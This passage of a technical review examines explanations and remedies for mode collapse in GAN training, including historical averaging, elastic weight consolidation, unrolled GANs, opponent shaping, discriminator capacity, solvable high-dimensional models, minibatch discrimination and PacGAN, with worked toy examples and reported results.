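Salimans and colleagues proposed historical averaging, which adds a penalty to each player's loss:

‖θ − (1/t) Σ θ[i]‖²

Here θ is the player's current weights, and the sum runs over its weights at the t previous updates. If the players are circling an equilibrium, the average of their past weights lies near the centre, so the penalty pulls them inward. Salimans and colleagues report that training with the penalty reached the equilibrium of small games in which ordinary gradient descent went into long orbits.

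"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" describes historical averaging as loosely inspired by fictitious play, a classical method in which each player gives its best response to the average of its opponent's past moves. The resemblance is loose because historical averaging keeps a player's weights close to their own past average and doesn't make the player respond to its opponent's past. Training the discriminator on samples from all earlier generators would come closer to fictitious play.

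In the two-mode example, suppose the discriminator is optimal for the average of all past generators, and the generator jumps to its best response every time. Whenever the average contains too much A, the generator produces only B, and vice versa. The average approaches an even split, so a collection of saved generators would cover both modes, but each generator still produces only one. For a single generator to cover both modes, its steps also have to be small.

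Liang and colleagues compared several forms of memory on the ring, with ten runs each. Their main method was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to each of the discriminator's weights in proportion to how much that weight mattered for earlier fakes, as measured by the squared gradient of the loss. Since an early discriminator is usually poor, they gradually discounted old information. The best-scoring version that used only EWC retained information from roughly the last 1,000 updates in a run of 25,000.

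They reported a symmetric KL divergence, which counts errors in both directions, and an inception score, which roughly measures quality and variety. Real data had an inception score of 7.87.

| Change to the discriminator | Symmetric KL (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.55 | 2.84 |
| Pull all weights towards zero | 15.19 | 5.97 |
| Spectral normalisation | 13.37 | 6.76 |
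| Discounted historical averaging | 13.32 | 7.31 |
| EWC | 11.90 | 7.67 |

EWC did best in this comparison, but two methods with no memory also helped a lot. Pulling the weights towards zero achieved more than half of EWC's reduction in KL divergence. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steep the discriminator can be, matched historical averaging on that measure. Much of the benefit may come from constraining the discriminator rather than from remembering old fakes.

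Liang and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on CIFAR-10 using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of real and generated images and is lower when they match better. EWC reduced FID from 41.4 to 34.8 for a basic convolutional GAN, but only from 27.2 to 25.5 for one that already used spectral normalisation. In a test on image captions, EWC made the generated text overlap more with human captions, but it also made the generated sentences slightly more similar to one another. Because of this loss of variety, the caption result doesn't support memory as a cure for collapse.

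A simpler option is to keep the old samples themselves. Liang and colleagues describe a method by Shrivastava and colleagues that fills half of each discriminator batch of fakes with samples from earlier generators. This needs storage and leaves less room for current samples. Thanh-Tung and Tran report that such a buffer reduced oscillation and produced sharper images when the samples were already fairly good. They doubt that a buffer can represent the full history of an image generator, because the number of samples needed to describe a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. That objection is less serious if the buffer only has to cover recent mistakes.

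*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) describes later uses of buffers in data-free distillation, where one network learns to imitate another from generated images because the original data are unavailable. As the generator changes, the imitating network forgets what it learned from earlier images, and replaying stored samples reduces this forgetting.

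Keeping old discriminators is riskier than keeping old samples. Metz and colleagues trained a generator on the ring against a group of recent discriminators, which didn't visibly improve stability. When they left longer gaps between the saved versions, training became less stable, and samples eventually left the plotted area. They hypothesize that each discriminator is accurate only in the regions where it was trained and, once frozen, can't correct its errors elsewhere, so the generator can exploit them. A buffer of old samples avoids this problem because the discriminator keeps learning.

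Other remedies try to give the discriminator knowledge that stays useful as the generator changes. Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018), in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, added a second training task that needs no labels and keeps the discriminator's internal features useful. *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training* (2021) instead adds discriminators that each concentrate on a few classes as new kinds of samples appear. It calls Thanh-Tung and Tran's proposals, which include giving real samples extra weight and using optimisers with momentum, "simplistic".

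The evidence on momentum is mixed. Momentum carries part of each past update into the next one, so Thanh-Tung and Tran regard it as a simple form of memory. On their ring, switching to Adam, a common optimiser with momentum, made the discriminator's gradients more stable. But Metz and colleagues' ordinary GAN still cycled with Adam, and Thanh-Tung and Tran also found that the digits generated by an MNIST GAN trained with Adam kept changing.

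Their extra weight on real samples did better in a test on CIFAR-10, where multiplying the real-data loss by 10 raised the average inception score from 2.05 to 3.38 over ten runs. Both scores are low compared with the 6.97 that Liang and colleagues reported for their basic convolutional GAN on the same dataset, so the weighting may mostly have improved a baseline that was performing badly.

### Unrolling the discriminator

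Unrolled GANs leave the discriminator's training unchanged. Instead, the generator's loss includes a simulation of how the discriminator would respond. For each generator update, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Copy the current discriminator weights, θ_D.
2. Train the copy for K steps against the current generator, and call the result θ_D^K.
3. Score the generator against this trained copy.
4. Compute the gradient for the generator's weights, θ_G, including their effect on the K training steps.
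5. Update the generator, discard the copy and give the real discriminator one ordinary step.

The generator therefore minimises the surrogate loss

f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = V(θ_G, θ_D^K(θ_G, θ_D))

With K = 0, this is the ordinary GAN loss. As K grows, the copy approaches a local optimum. If that optimum is also the best discriminator for the current generator, the loss approaches the generator's true objective in the min-max game.

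The generator influences f_K both directly and through the copy's training, so the gradient has two terms:

df_K/dθ_G = ∂V/∂θ_G + (∂V/∂θ_D^K) · (dθ_D^K/dθ_G)

The first term treats the trained copy as fixed. Used alone, it would still push every sample towards the point where the copy's score is highest. The second term accounts for how a slightly different generator would have changed the copy's training. If the generator put more probability on one point, the copy would learn to give that point a lower score, which would raise the generator's loss. The second term includes this increase, so it discourages the generator from concentrating its outputs.

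As K grows, however, the copy approaches an optimum, where ∂V/∂θ_D^K is zero, so the second term vanishes. The first term alone then gives the correct gradient, by the envelope theorem. The second term matters most when the copy has been updated against the generator but has not yet reached an optimum.

A small change to the xy game makes this visible. Let V = xy − y²/2. The discriminator now has a best response, y = x, which gives V = x²/2. The correct slope for the generator is therefore x. Suppose that the discriminator starts at y = 0 and the copy takes K steps of size 0.1:

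| K | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10x | 0.09x | 0.19x |
| 5 | 0.41x | 0.24x | 0.65x |
| 10 | 0.65x | 0.23x | 0.88x |
| 50 | 0.99x | 0.01x | 1.00x |

Five steps with both terms give the same slope as ten steps with only the first. In this game, adding the second term is equivalent to doubling K for any K, because the error is 0.9^K with the first term alone and 0.9^(2K) with both. The same equivalence holds in the original xy game, but there the second term grows with K instead of vanishing, because the discriminator has no best response unless x is zero.

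Metz and colleagues found a similar ratio on the ring. At first, training became stable at three unrolling steps with or without the second term. They suspected that this simple discriminator was already almost optimal at every update, so they made it lag by giving the generator five updates for each discriminator update. Training then needed five unrolling steps to become stable with both terms and ten with only the first.

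Unrolling also differs from training the discriminator for K steps between generator updates. That training supplies only the first term of the generator's gradient, and the discriminator keeps all K steps, whereas unrolling discards them.

In the original xy game, K real discriminator steps give a matrix with top row 1 − Kη², −η and bottom row Kη, 1. Its determinant is 1 for every K, so extra steps change the shape of the orbit but don't make it shrink. Unrolling for K steps gives a determinant of 1 − (2K − 1)η². At K = 10 and η = 0.1, that is 0.81, and the players approach the equilibrium without circling it. The contrast would be less sharp in practice, because a real discriminator has a curved loss and can benefit from extra steps.

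### How well unrolling works

On the ring, the GAN with ten unrolling steps soon spread its samples over all eight clusters and kept covering them. Unrolling 20 steps also fixed the generator that drew digits column by column.

Stacked MNIST gives a more demanding test, with 1,000 combinations of digits. Metz and colleagues found that reasonably large GANs covered all of them without unrolling, so they deliberately used small networks. They drew 25,600 samples from each generator and obtained these averages:

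| Discriminator size relative to generator | Measure | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Modes found | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One quarter | Reverse KL | 5.99 | 5.91 | 4.67 | 4.66 |
| One half | Modes found | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |
| One half | Reverse KL | 2.58 | 2.44 | 1.66 | 1.43 |

For the quarter-size discriminator, ten steps increased the number of modes more than tenfold, a gain far larger than the standard errors of about 21 and 75. But the reverse KL was 4.66, the same as for an even spread over only nine or ten modes, so most of the 327 modes must have been very rare.

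The half-size results are less certain. The rise from 628 to 817 modes is only slightly larger than the standard error of the first figure (141), and the drop at K = 1 is also within the noise. The improvement in reverse KL is somewhat clearer. Its final value corresponds to an even spread over about 240 modes.

Metz and colleagues suggest that unrolling effectively gives the discriminator more capacity, because the trained copy can respond to the generator's particular faults. This would explain why the weaker discriminator benefited more. It would also mean that unrolling partly compensates for a discriminator that is too small, so a larger one might be a simpler solution.

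They also tested variety within a mode by colouring the digits at random and comparing the colours of real and generated images. One unrolling step made the match worse at all three network sizes. Five steps improved it at every size, but ten steps did no better than ordinary training for the smallest networks. They suspect that a single step introduces oscillations. One step is enough to stop the cycling in the xy game, so that game is a poor guide to how many steps a real network needs.

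On CIFAR-10, the generated pictures looked equally good and varied with or without unrolling. To check for missing images, Metz and colleagues searched for the noise input that made each generator's output most closely match a training image. The average squared error fell from 0.0231 without unrolling to 0.0181 with ten unrolling steps. Of the four settings they compared, ten steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images and ordinary training for less than 1%. This suggests that the ordinary GAN had dropped parts of the data that a viewer wouldn't notice were missing.

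The gains from unrolling haven't transferred reliably to other setups. In the stacked-MNIST comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, an unrolled GAN covered only 48.7 modes, while a standard convolutional GAN covered 99. This doesn't directly contradict the results of Metz and colleagues, because the network designs, discriminator sizes and numbers of unrolling steps were different.

The computation needed for each generator update also grows in proportion to K, because the algorithm runs K discriminator updates and then backpropagates through all of them. Ten steps are still far fewer than the tens of thousands that Goodfellow estimates for full optimisation.

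Nagarajan and Kolter approximate unrolling with less computation. They add a penalty to the generator's loss proportional to ‖∂V/∂θ_D‖², the squared norm of the discriminator's gradient. A short gradient step by the discriminator raises V by approximately the step size times this quantity, so the penalty closely resembles one-step unrolling. In the xy game the two methods are identical, because the discriminator's gradient is x and both add ηx² to the generator's loss.

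On the ring, their method spread the samples out quickly, whereas a GAN with ten unrolling steps first explored a few clusters and then redistributed its samples. They describe these experiments as preliminary, and their theory covers only behaviour near an equilibrium, so it doesn't guarantee that training will escape collapse.

### Shaping how another player learns

In an unrolled GAN, each generator update depends partly on how it will affect what the discriminator learns next. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) develops the same idea for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in a method called LOLA, and cites unrolled GANs as a similar proposal.

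A LOLA agent with weights θ₁ doesn't simply maximise its return against the other agent's current weights, θ₂. It maximises its return after the other agent's expected update:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can change its own behaviour to steer the other's learning. Unrolled GANs need an end-to-end differentiable loss, which most reinforcement learning problems lack. Foerster and colleagues therefore derived a version that estimates the necessary gradients from sampled play.

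The main test of LOLA was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Agents that treated each other as fixed mostly learned to defect. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's previous move, and so they cooperated. Repeated matching pennies is a closer parallel to a GAN. It is a game of pure conflict in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and LOLA agents converged to its equilibrium.

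Foerster and colleagues contrast LOLA with an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, in which an agent predicts the other's next weights and responds to them as if they were fixed. The earlier method corresponds to using only the first term of the unrolled gradient. LOLA focuses on the term that captures the agent's influence on the other's update, and its original version left out part of the prediction effect. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) found that keeping both terms is key to stability. In the xy game, each term contributes ηx of the total 2ηx. With only one of them, an anticipating generator that faces an ordinary discriminator returns to the closed orbit.

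Anticipating an opponent's reply can also cause problems. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* shows that LOLA can push players away from an equilibrium even when they start exactly on it, a limitation that *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) also notes. *COLA* (2022) traces another problem to LOLA's assumption that the other agent is an ordinary learner that will adapt to its moves, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

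Unrolled GANs largely avoid this second problem because only the generator anticipates the other network's reply. The discriminator does learn in the ordinary way, although it takes one real step where the generator may have simulated ten. Metz and colleagues considered unrolling the generator for the discriminator's updates too, but left this for future work. They unrolled the discriminator to approximate the inner maximisation of the min-max game, which gives no reason to change the discriminator's loss. They also observed that the discriminator overpowers the generator more often than the reverse, so giving only the generator this extra information could help balance the two.

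## Explanations that do not depend on a momentary weakness

Most of the explanations so far attribute mode collapse to a discriminator whose scores are out of date or that has forgotten something, so a discriminator that kept up would correct the problem. Several rival explanations attribute it to causes that more discriminator training would not fix, such as the size of the discriminator or the shape of the generator.

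### Discriminators too small to notice

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out how little variety is enough to satisfy a discriminator with p weights. Draw m points at random from the data distribution, and let the generator produce only those points, equally often. With near certainty, no discriminator of that size can tell this generator from the full data distribution by more than ε once

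m ≥ c · p · Δ² · log(L · L_φ · p/ε) / ε²

Here c is a constant, Δ bounds the loss, L limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes with its weights, and L_φ limits how sharply the loss changes with that output. Apart from constants and the logarithm, m scales as p/ε².

A fixed discriminator's average output on m random data points is within ε of its average over all the data when m is about 1/ε². The generator's points must meet this condition for every possible discriminator at once. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially with the number of parameters, p, which multiplies the required m by roughly p. More real data doesn't help the discriminator, because the limit is on the functions it can represent.

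Such a generator also gains little by changing. Arora and colleagues prove that a mixture of about p/ε² generators, each stuck on a single output, forms an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere, so neither side can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. The discriminator's weakness in this case is permanent and doesn't come from lagging behind the generator in training.

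This collapse is unusual because the m outputs are a random draw from the data, so every sizeable mode appears among them in about the right proportion. The generator would still draw lizards, but only a limited number of different ones. For continuous data, this is still the worst possible collapse under the (ε, δ) definition, because the set of all outputs except those m holds all of the data's probability and none of the generator's. The theorem therefore explains repeated images much better than missing modes. It can't explain why an ordinary GAN trained on the ring of eight clusters produces only one, since even a small network can tell one cluster from eight.

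A discriminator can permanently fail to detect a missing mode only if it can't represent the difference between the generator's output and the data. For example, suppose the data are split evenly between −1 and 1, and the discriminator's score is always some multiple of x². A generator that always outputs 1 then gets the same average score as the data, whatever the multiple.

Arora and Zhang designed the birthday-paradox test to find out whether trained GANs produce so few distinct outputs. Their estimate of fewer than 160,000 distinct faces is compatible with the theorem but doesn't follow from it. With a million weights and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, about 600 times as many. Under the theorem, that many outputs are enough to fool the discriminator, but fewer may also be enough.

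Varying the size of the discriminator gave better evidence. Arora and Zhang ran what they call a crude first test with eight widths, the widest having about 64 times as many weights as the narrowest. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off.

The discriminator's size can't fully explain a GAN's lack of variety. Arora and Zhang also tested adversarially learned inference (ALI), a GAN that learns to map images back to noise as well as noise to images. They gave ALI a discriminator of roughly the same size as the standard GAN's, but duplicates became likely only in batches of about 1,000 faces, which implies that ALI could produce about a million distinct faces.

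Arora and colleagues proposed training several generators and discriminators together as a remedy. Using five of each raised the inception score on CIFAR-10 from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN with five times as many weights reached 7.34. But when Arora and Zhang tested a three-part mixture on faces, duplicates appeared at the same batch size as for a single GAN. The mixture may have improved image quality more than variety.

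### Losses that tolerate missing modes

An older explanation attributes mode collapse to the divergence that training minimises. Suppose a single Gaussian is fitted to data in two separate clusters. Minimising KL(data‖generator) stretches it over both, while minimising KL(generator‖data) places it on one. Many researchers thought the original GAN's Jensen–Shannon divergence behaved like KL(generator‖data).

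The comparison is only partly right, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric. It is 0.036 when the generator drops a mode that holds 10% of the data, and also when the generator places 10% of its samples where there are no data. KL(data‖generator) is infinite for the first error, and KL(generator‖data) is infinite for the second. The original loss therefore penalizes missing modes less than KL(data‖generator) does, but it doesn't favor them over bad samples. All three divergences also reach their minimum when the generator matches the data, so the best generator depends on the choice of divergence only when no available generator can match the data.

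In his tutorial, Goodfellow gives two reasons to doubt that the choice of divergence causes mode collapse. First, GANs that approximately minimise KL(data‖generator) also collapse. Second, KL(generator‖data) favours as many modes as the generator has the capacity to cover, whereas GANs often cover fewer.

The first reply has a gap, because those GANs minimise the intended divergence only if the discriminator is optimal. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a Gaussian and a finite sample from it is log 2, the largest possible value, however large the sample. Yet a discriminator of limited size can barely distinguish the two once the sample is big enough. Changing the intended divergence may therefore barely change the objective the generator is actually trained on, so Goodfellow's observation is weaker evidence about the true divergences than it seems. But the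 same point weakens the explanation he was attacking even more, because no real GAN minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence either.

### Generators that cannot jump

A generator is normally a continuous function, and its noise usually comes from a distribution without gaps, such as a Gaussian. Continuous functions map connected sets to connected sets, so if the data form separate clusters, the generator has to either miss some clusters or place some samples between them.

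The steeper a generator can be, the fewer samples it has to place in the gap between clusters. Suppose the noise is a single standard normal number and the data form two equal clusters separated by a gap of width 2. If the output can change at most 20 times as fast as the noise, crossing the gap takes a noise interval of length at least 0.1. In the middle of the distribution, an interval of that length contains about 4% of the samples. If the output can change 200 times as fast, the share falls to 0.4%. A continuous generator cannot cover the two clusters exactly, but it can come very close if it is steep enough.

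The ring of eight clusters shows the same thing in practice. Unrolling changed the generator's loss but not its network, and the generator then covered all eight clusters. The ordinary GAN therefore stayed on one cluster even though its network could represent all eight.

In *Evolution of Discriminator and Generator Gradients in GAN Training*, Gao and Li (2025) connect steepness to the course of training, which they describe as moving from fitting to collapse. They link collapse to mode mixture, in which samples fall between modes, and measure the severity of mixture by the generator's steepness. They combine this measure with the discriminator's gradient to detect when fitting gives way to collapse, and stop training at that point. They report that this rule worked on synthetic data, MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. If collapse follows a good fit, the generator was evidently able to cover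 the data and something later drove it away, which again counts against explaining collapse by a fixed limit on the generator. Early stopping avoids the collapse phase but does not show what causes it.

A generator also can't move its samples independently, because they all depend on the same weights. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) replaces the generator with a collection of particles and a kernel, a function that sets how strongly moving one particle drags the others along. Varying the kernel produced a transition to mode collapse. Because this coupling limits how the samples move, it can matter even when the network can represent every mode.

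### Kinks and finite steps

The two toy models in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* show how an overshoot can become a lasting collapse. The generator has a single weight, a, which scales the noise. The correct value of a is 1, and when a is 0, every output is the same.

In one model, the discriminator's score is b|x|, and the generator tries to lower it. Suppose a starts too large. The discriminator raises b to penalise large outputs, so the generator shrinks them. By the time a reaches 1, b is still positive, and a keeps falling. The score has a kink at zero, where its slope pushes outputs inwards from both sides and presses them onto one point. With a penalty of strength c on large b, where c is below 1, the generator collapses if its starting value exceeds

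1 + exp(cπ / √(1 − c²))

This threshold is 2.37 at c = 0.1 and 2.90 at c = 0.2, so a generator that starts at 2.5 collapses under the weaker penalty but not under the stronger one.

The other model has a smooth score, *bx*²/2. With infinitely small steps and no penalty, the two players would circle the solution forever and *a* would never reach zero. With finite steps, the orbit widens, as in the *xy* game with simultaneous updates. Each lap brings *a* closer to zero until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. It then stays there because its gradient is proportional to *a*. The proof covers only very weak penalties, below about 0.0007 for a step size of 0.1.

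Both collapses disappear if the discriminator is always optimal. The generator's loss is then proportional to (|a| − 1)² or (a² − 1)², and training finds the right answer from any start except zero. So these mechanisms complement the lag explanation by adding a reason it lacked for why the generator might not swing back.

The original Wasserstein GAN clips the critic's weights to keep its scores from changing too sharply. Delgadino, Suassuna and Cabrera (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, show that in the limit of very large networks, clipping also introduces a discontinuity into the equations that describe how the weights change during training.

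### A GAN that can be solved exactly

Wang, Hu and Lu (2018), in *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN*, found a setting in which collapse needs neither an overshoot nor an exploited error. The real data consist of a few hidden features plus background noise, in a space with very many dimensions. Each feature is a direction in which the data vary, and is the model's equivalent of a mode. The generator has the same form as the data and must learn these directions. The discriminator is trained to find a single direction in which real samples vary more than generated ones. As the number of dimensions grows, the random course of training converges to the solution of a differential equation.

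Their example has two features, with variances 5 and 3. The learning rate is τ = 0.2 for the discriminator and 0.04 for the generator. Changing only the noise variance η gave three different outcomes:

| Noise variance η | τη² | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Oscillation |
| 2 | 0.8 | The generator learns both features |
| 4 | 3.2 | The generator learns only the stronger feature |

For these settings, Wang and colleagues' condition for success is that τη² is at least 0.5 and below 3, the variance of the weaker feature. Above 5, the generator would learn neither feature.

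*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) extends the model, and its equations show the cause of the collapse. Before the generator has learned anything, the discriminator's alignment with a feature of variance λ grows at the rate τ(λ − τη²). If τη² exceeds λ, the noise in the updates destroys the alignment faster than the signal builds it. The discriminator therefore never learns the feature, and the generator gets no training signal for it.

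This leads to the unexpected prediction that *halving* the discriminator's learning rate in the collapsed run would lower τη² to 1.6, inside the new success range of 1 to 3. In the oscillating run, doubling the rate would raise τη² to 0.4, above a new lower limit of 0.25. Doubling it in the noisy run would lose both features. Speeding up the discriminator, as the lag explanation suggests, would therefore cure the oscillation but worsen the collapse.

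Forgetting does no harm in the successful run because the generator keeps both features. The discriminator detects the stronger feature first, forgets it once the generator has learned it, and then detects the weaker one.

Bond and Doğan also allow correlated features. Suppose the learning threshold is 1 and two features each have variance 0.8, which is too low for the generator to learn them separately. If their covariance is 0.6, the direction in which they rise together has variance 1.4, and the direction in which one rises as the other falls has variance 0.2. The generator can then learn how the features vary together but miss how they differ.

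They also consider a generator that assumes the wrong feature strengths. By their conditions, the perfect solution in the successful example above is unstable if the generator gives the stronger feature a variance below 4.25 instead of 5.

The model's discriminator depends only on averages of squares and products, so, as in the x² example, it can never distinguish distributions that share those averages. Bond and Doğan present their mechanisms as hypotheses for deeper networks, and results from a linear generator can support little more than that.

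### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ in what should happen to the missing modes and in what should bring them back:

| Explanation | Missing modes during training | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated scores | Change over time | Smaller generator steps or a discriminator that keeps up |
| Discriminator too small | Can stay missing | A larger discriminator |
| Choice of divergence | Stay missing | A different loss |
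| Limited generator | Stay missing, or samples fill the gaps | A larger or steeper generator |
| Noise hides weak features | Stay missing, weakest first | A slower discriminator |

On the ring, the generator's samples move from cluster to cluster. No explanation that predicts fixed omissions can account for this on its own. *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks* characterises mode collapse by such switching, but that would exclude the collapsed state of Wang and colleagues' model, which does not move. There is less evidence for image GANs. The birthday-paradox test examines a generator at one moment, so the 160,000 faces could be a different 160,000 later in training. Pooling samples from several stages of training and looking for duplicates between them would help show whether the set changes.

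Larger discriminators often help, as in Arora and Zhang's test and on stacked MNIST. This fits the capacity explanation, but it also fits the lag explanation, because a larger network may adapt to the generator faster. Training a discriminator of the same size for longer is a cleaner test, and the results weigh against the lag explanation. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018) reports experiments that restarted a large image GAN from a point ten or twenty thousand updates before it collapsed. Taking more discriminator steps per generator step either had no effect or delayed the collapse while crippling training. However, that collapse was a general breakdown of training, which may not have the same cause as a loss of modes.

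Extra training steps can move a discriminator further from the optimum. In the toy GAN of *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (2017), the discriminator labels certain intervals as real data. If an interval lies entirely where generated samples are denser than real data, training shrinks it, and with enough steps its width reaches zero. The interval can then never widen again, and it gives the generator no gradient.

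*On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs* (2018) separates capacity from the other causes more directly by training a generator against discriminators of different strengths. The strongest discriminator represented all the modes before the generator had learned them, so the discriminator's capacity was not the obstacle. Gradients from the weaker discriminators helped the generator find the missing modes. The problem looks like the one in the Coulomb GAN example, where distant samples have no gradient to follow.

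Collapse at a fixed point would be the clearest evidence that collapse does not depend on timing, but it is known mostly from theory. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* gives a simple case in which the data are symmetric around a centre. A generator that puts everything at that centre can receive zero gradient because the pulls from all sides cancel, although a small perturbation might still move it away.

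To find the cause of collapse in a real GAN, one could freeze the collapsed generator and train a new discriminator of the same size from scratch. If the new discriminator separates real from generated samples and the old one can't, the old one was out of date or had lost something it learned earlier. If only a larger discriminator succeeds, limited capacity is the more likely cause. If the old discriminator already separates them but the generator stays collapsed during training, the problem is in the gradient or the generator itself.

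## Discriminators that judge several samples at once

A larger, slower or freshly trained discriminator still scores each sample separately. As Salimans and colleagues pointed out, its scores therefore don't indicate whether the outputs are too alike, and its gradients can't separate outputs that have already become identical.

One remedy for mode collapse is to let the discriminator see several samples together. It then makes a set-level judgement, meaning that its score depends on the whole collection. Set-level rewards for language models use the same idea.

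### Minibatch discrimination

Neural networks train on small batches of samples, and minibatch discrimination compares the samples within a batch. Salimans and colleagues add one layer to the discriminator, which works as follows:

1. The earlier layers turn each sample xᵢ into a list of A features, f(xᵢ).
2. The new layer multiplies f(xᵢ) by a learned tensor T, an array of A × B × C numbers. This gives a matrix Mᵢ with B rows of C numbers.
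3. For each row b, the layer computes the L1 distance between samples i and j, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their rows.
4. A negative exponential turns the distance into a closeness, c_b(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖Mᵢ,b − Mⱼ,b‖). It is 1 for identical rows and approaches 0 for distant ones.
5. The layer adds up each sample's closeness to the rest of the batch, giving B sums per sample.
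6. It attaches these sums to f(xᵢ) and passes the result to the next layer.

The layer compares real samples only with real ones and generated samples only with generated ones. The discriminator still outputs one probability per sample, but it can now use the rest of the batch as side information.

In a batch of three samples with B and C both equal to 1, each sample has a single number instead of a matrix. If two samples are identical and the numbers are 0, 0 and 2, the closeness is 1 for the identical pair and exp(−2), or 0.135, for each of the other two pairs. Excluding each sample's closeness to itself, the sums are 1.135, 1.135 and 0.271. For a more varied batch with the numbers 0, 2 and 4, the sums are 0.154, 0.271 and 0.154. If real batches look like the varied one, a sum above 1 is strong evidence of a fake, however good the picture is.

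The layer computes the closeness of two samples at L1 distance d as exp(−d), which is steepest when d is almost zero, so near-duplicates get the strongest push apart. With exp(−d²), the push would fade as the samples merged. Exact duplicates get no push even with exp(−d), because the L1 distance has a kink at zero and standard software assigns it a slope of zero there, so the layer works best before collapse is complete.

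On MNIST, human annotators correctly told the resulting digits from real ones in 52.4% of 2,000 votes, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, removing the minibatch layer lowered the inception score more than removing the class labels did, and historical averaging did not make up for the loss.

The layer failed at another task. Salimans and colleagues also trained discriminators to classify images from a handful of labelled examples, and for this purpose they report that minibatch discrimination "does not work at all". Feature matching worked much better. It trains the generator to match the average features of real data:

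‖E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]‖²

This loss also evaluates samples as a set, because it depends on the average over many of them. However, a generator could satisfy it with a single output whose features equal the average, and in practice generators trained with it produced worse-looking digits than those trained with minibatch discrimination.

### Packing

Lin and colleagues' PacGAN uses a simpler design. It joins m samples, either all real or all generated, into one input called a pack and gives the pack a single label. The discriminator estimates the probability that the whole pack is real. Only the discriminator's input layer grows. For images, PacGAN stacks the m pictures as extra colour channels. The generator and the loss stay the same.

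Packing breaks the linearity behind the best-response argument. With packs of two and a fixed discriminator, the generator's part of the value function is

Σ p_G(x) · p_G(y) · log(1 − D(x, y))

where the sum runs over all pairs of outputs x and y. Each term contains two of the generator's probabilities, so the sum is a polynomial of degree 2 in the output distribution. With packs of m, the degree is m. Unlike a weighted average, such a polynomial can be lowest at a mixture.

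In the earlier example, the data is split evenly between modes A and B. Suppose the discriminator gives a score of 1/3 to the packs AA and BB, and 0.9 to packs with one of each. A generator that produces only A or only B has a loss of −0.41. With an even split, half of all packs are mixed and the loss is −1.35, the lowest possible, so the generator's best response is now to cover both modes equally.

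A discriminator trained to optimality against a single, unchanging generator does not have these scores. If the generator makes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the optimal scores are 0.41 for AA, 0.51 for a mixed pack and 0.61 for BB, so the generator's best response is still to produce only B. This holds for any pack size. The samples in a pack are independent, so the odds that the pack is real are the product of the odds for its members, and the highest-scoring pack repeats the highest-scoring single output.

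But packing can help counter mode cycling if the discriminator learns from several past generators, either because it updates slowly or because it trains on a buffer of old samples. Suppose the generator alternates between all A and all B, and the discriminator fits the fakes from both phases. Half of the fake packs are AA and half are BB, while half of the real packs are mixed. The optimal scores are 1/3 for AA and BB and 1 for mixed packs, close to those in the example. Without packing, the same history contains equal amounts of A and B, like the data, so both modes score 1/2 and the scores don't push the generator towards variety.

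### How packing changes the penalty

Against an up-to-date discriminator, packing changes how heavily different faults count. Recall Q1, which misses the lowest fifth of the data, and Q2, which covers everything in slightly wrong proportions. Their total variation distances from the data are equal for single samples, but the distance between a pack of real samples and a pack of generated ones grows much faster for Q1:

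| Samples per pack | Distance for Q1 | Distance for Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.284 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.341 |

A single sample from the lowest fifth proves that a pack didn't come from Q1. The chance that m real samples include at least one from that fifth is 1 − 0.8^m, which is the distance for Q1 in the table. Q2 can produce every real sample, so no single sample rules it out, and the discriminator can only judge whether a pack has suspiciously many samples from the upper half.

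Lin and colleagues generalise this in a series of theorems. Theorem 3 gives the smallest and largest distances possible between packs of m samples for any pair of data and generator distributions with single-sample distance τ. The largest is 1 − (1 − τ)^m, which Q1 reaches. Packs of two may not increase the distance at all. For example, if the data are split 0.6/0.4 between two outputs and the generator produces them 0.4/0.6, the distance stays at 0.2.

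Theorem 4 considers only pairs that exhibit (ε, δ)-mode collapse. The maximum stays the same, but the minimum rises as the collapse gets worse, so badly collapsed generators all lie near the top of the range. A companion theorem shows that pairs without strong collapse lie lower. In one example, with τ = 0.11, the ranges for a collapsed family and a less collapsed one overlap for small packs but separate completely at about five samples per pack.

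Total variation is symmetric, so packing penalises a generator that produces things absent from the data as heavily as one that misses part of the data. A generator that matches the data 80% of the time and produces noise otherwise gets exactly the same penalties as Q1. These theorems therefore don't show that packing favours variety over quality. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the symmetry, and their companion theorem has to exclude both faults.

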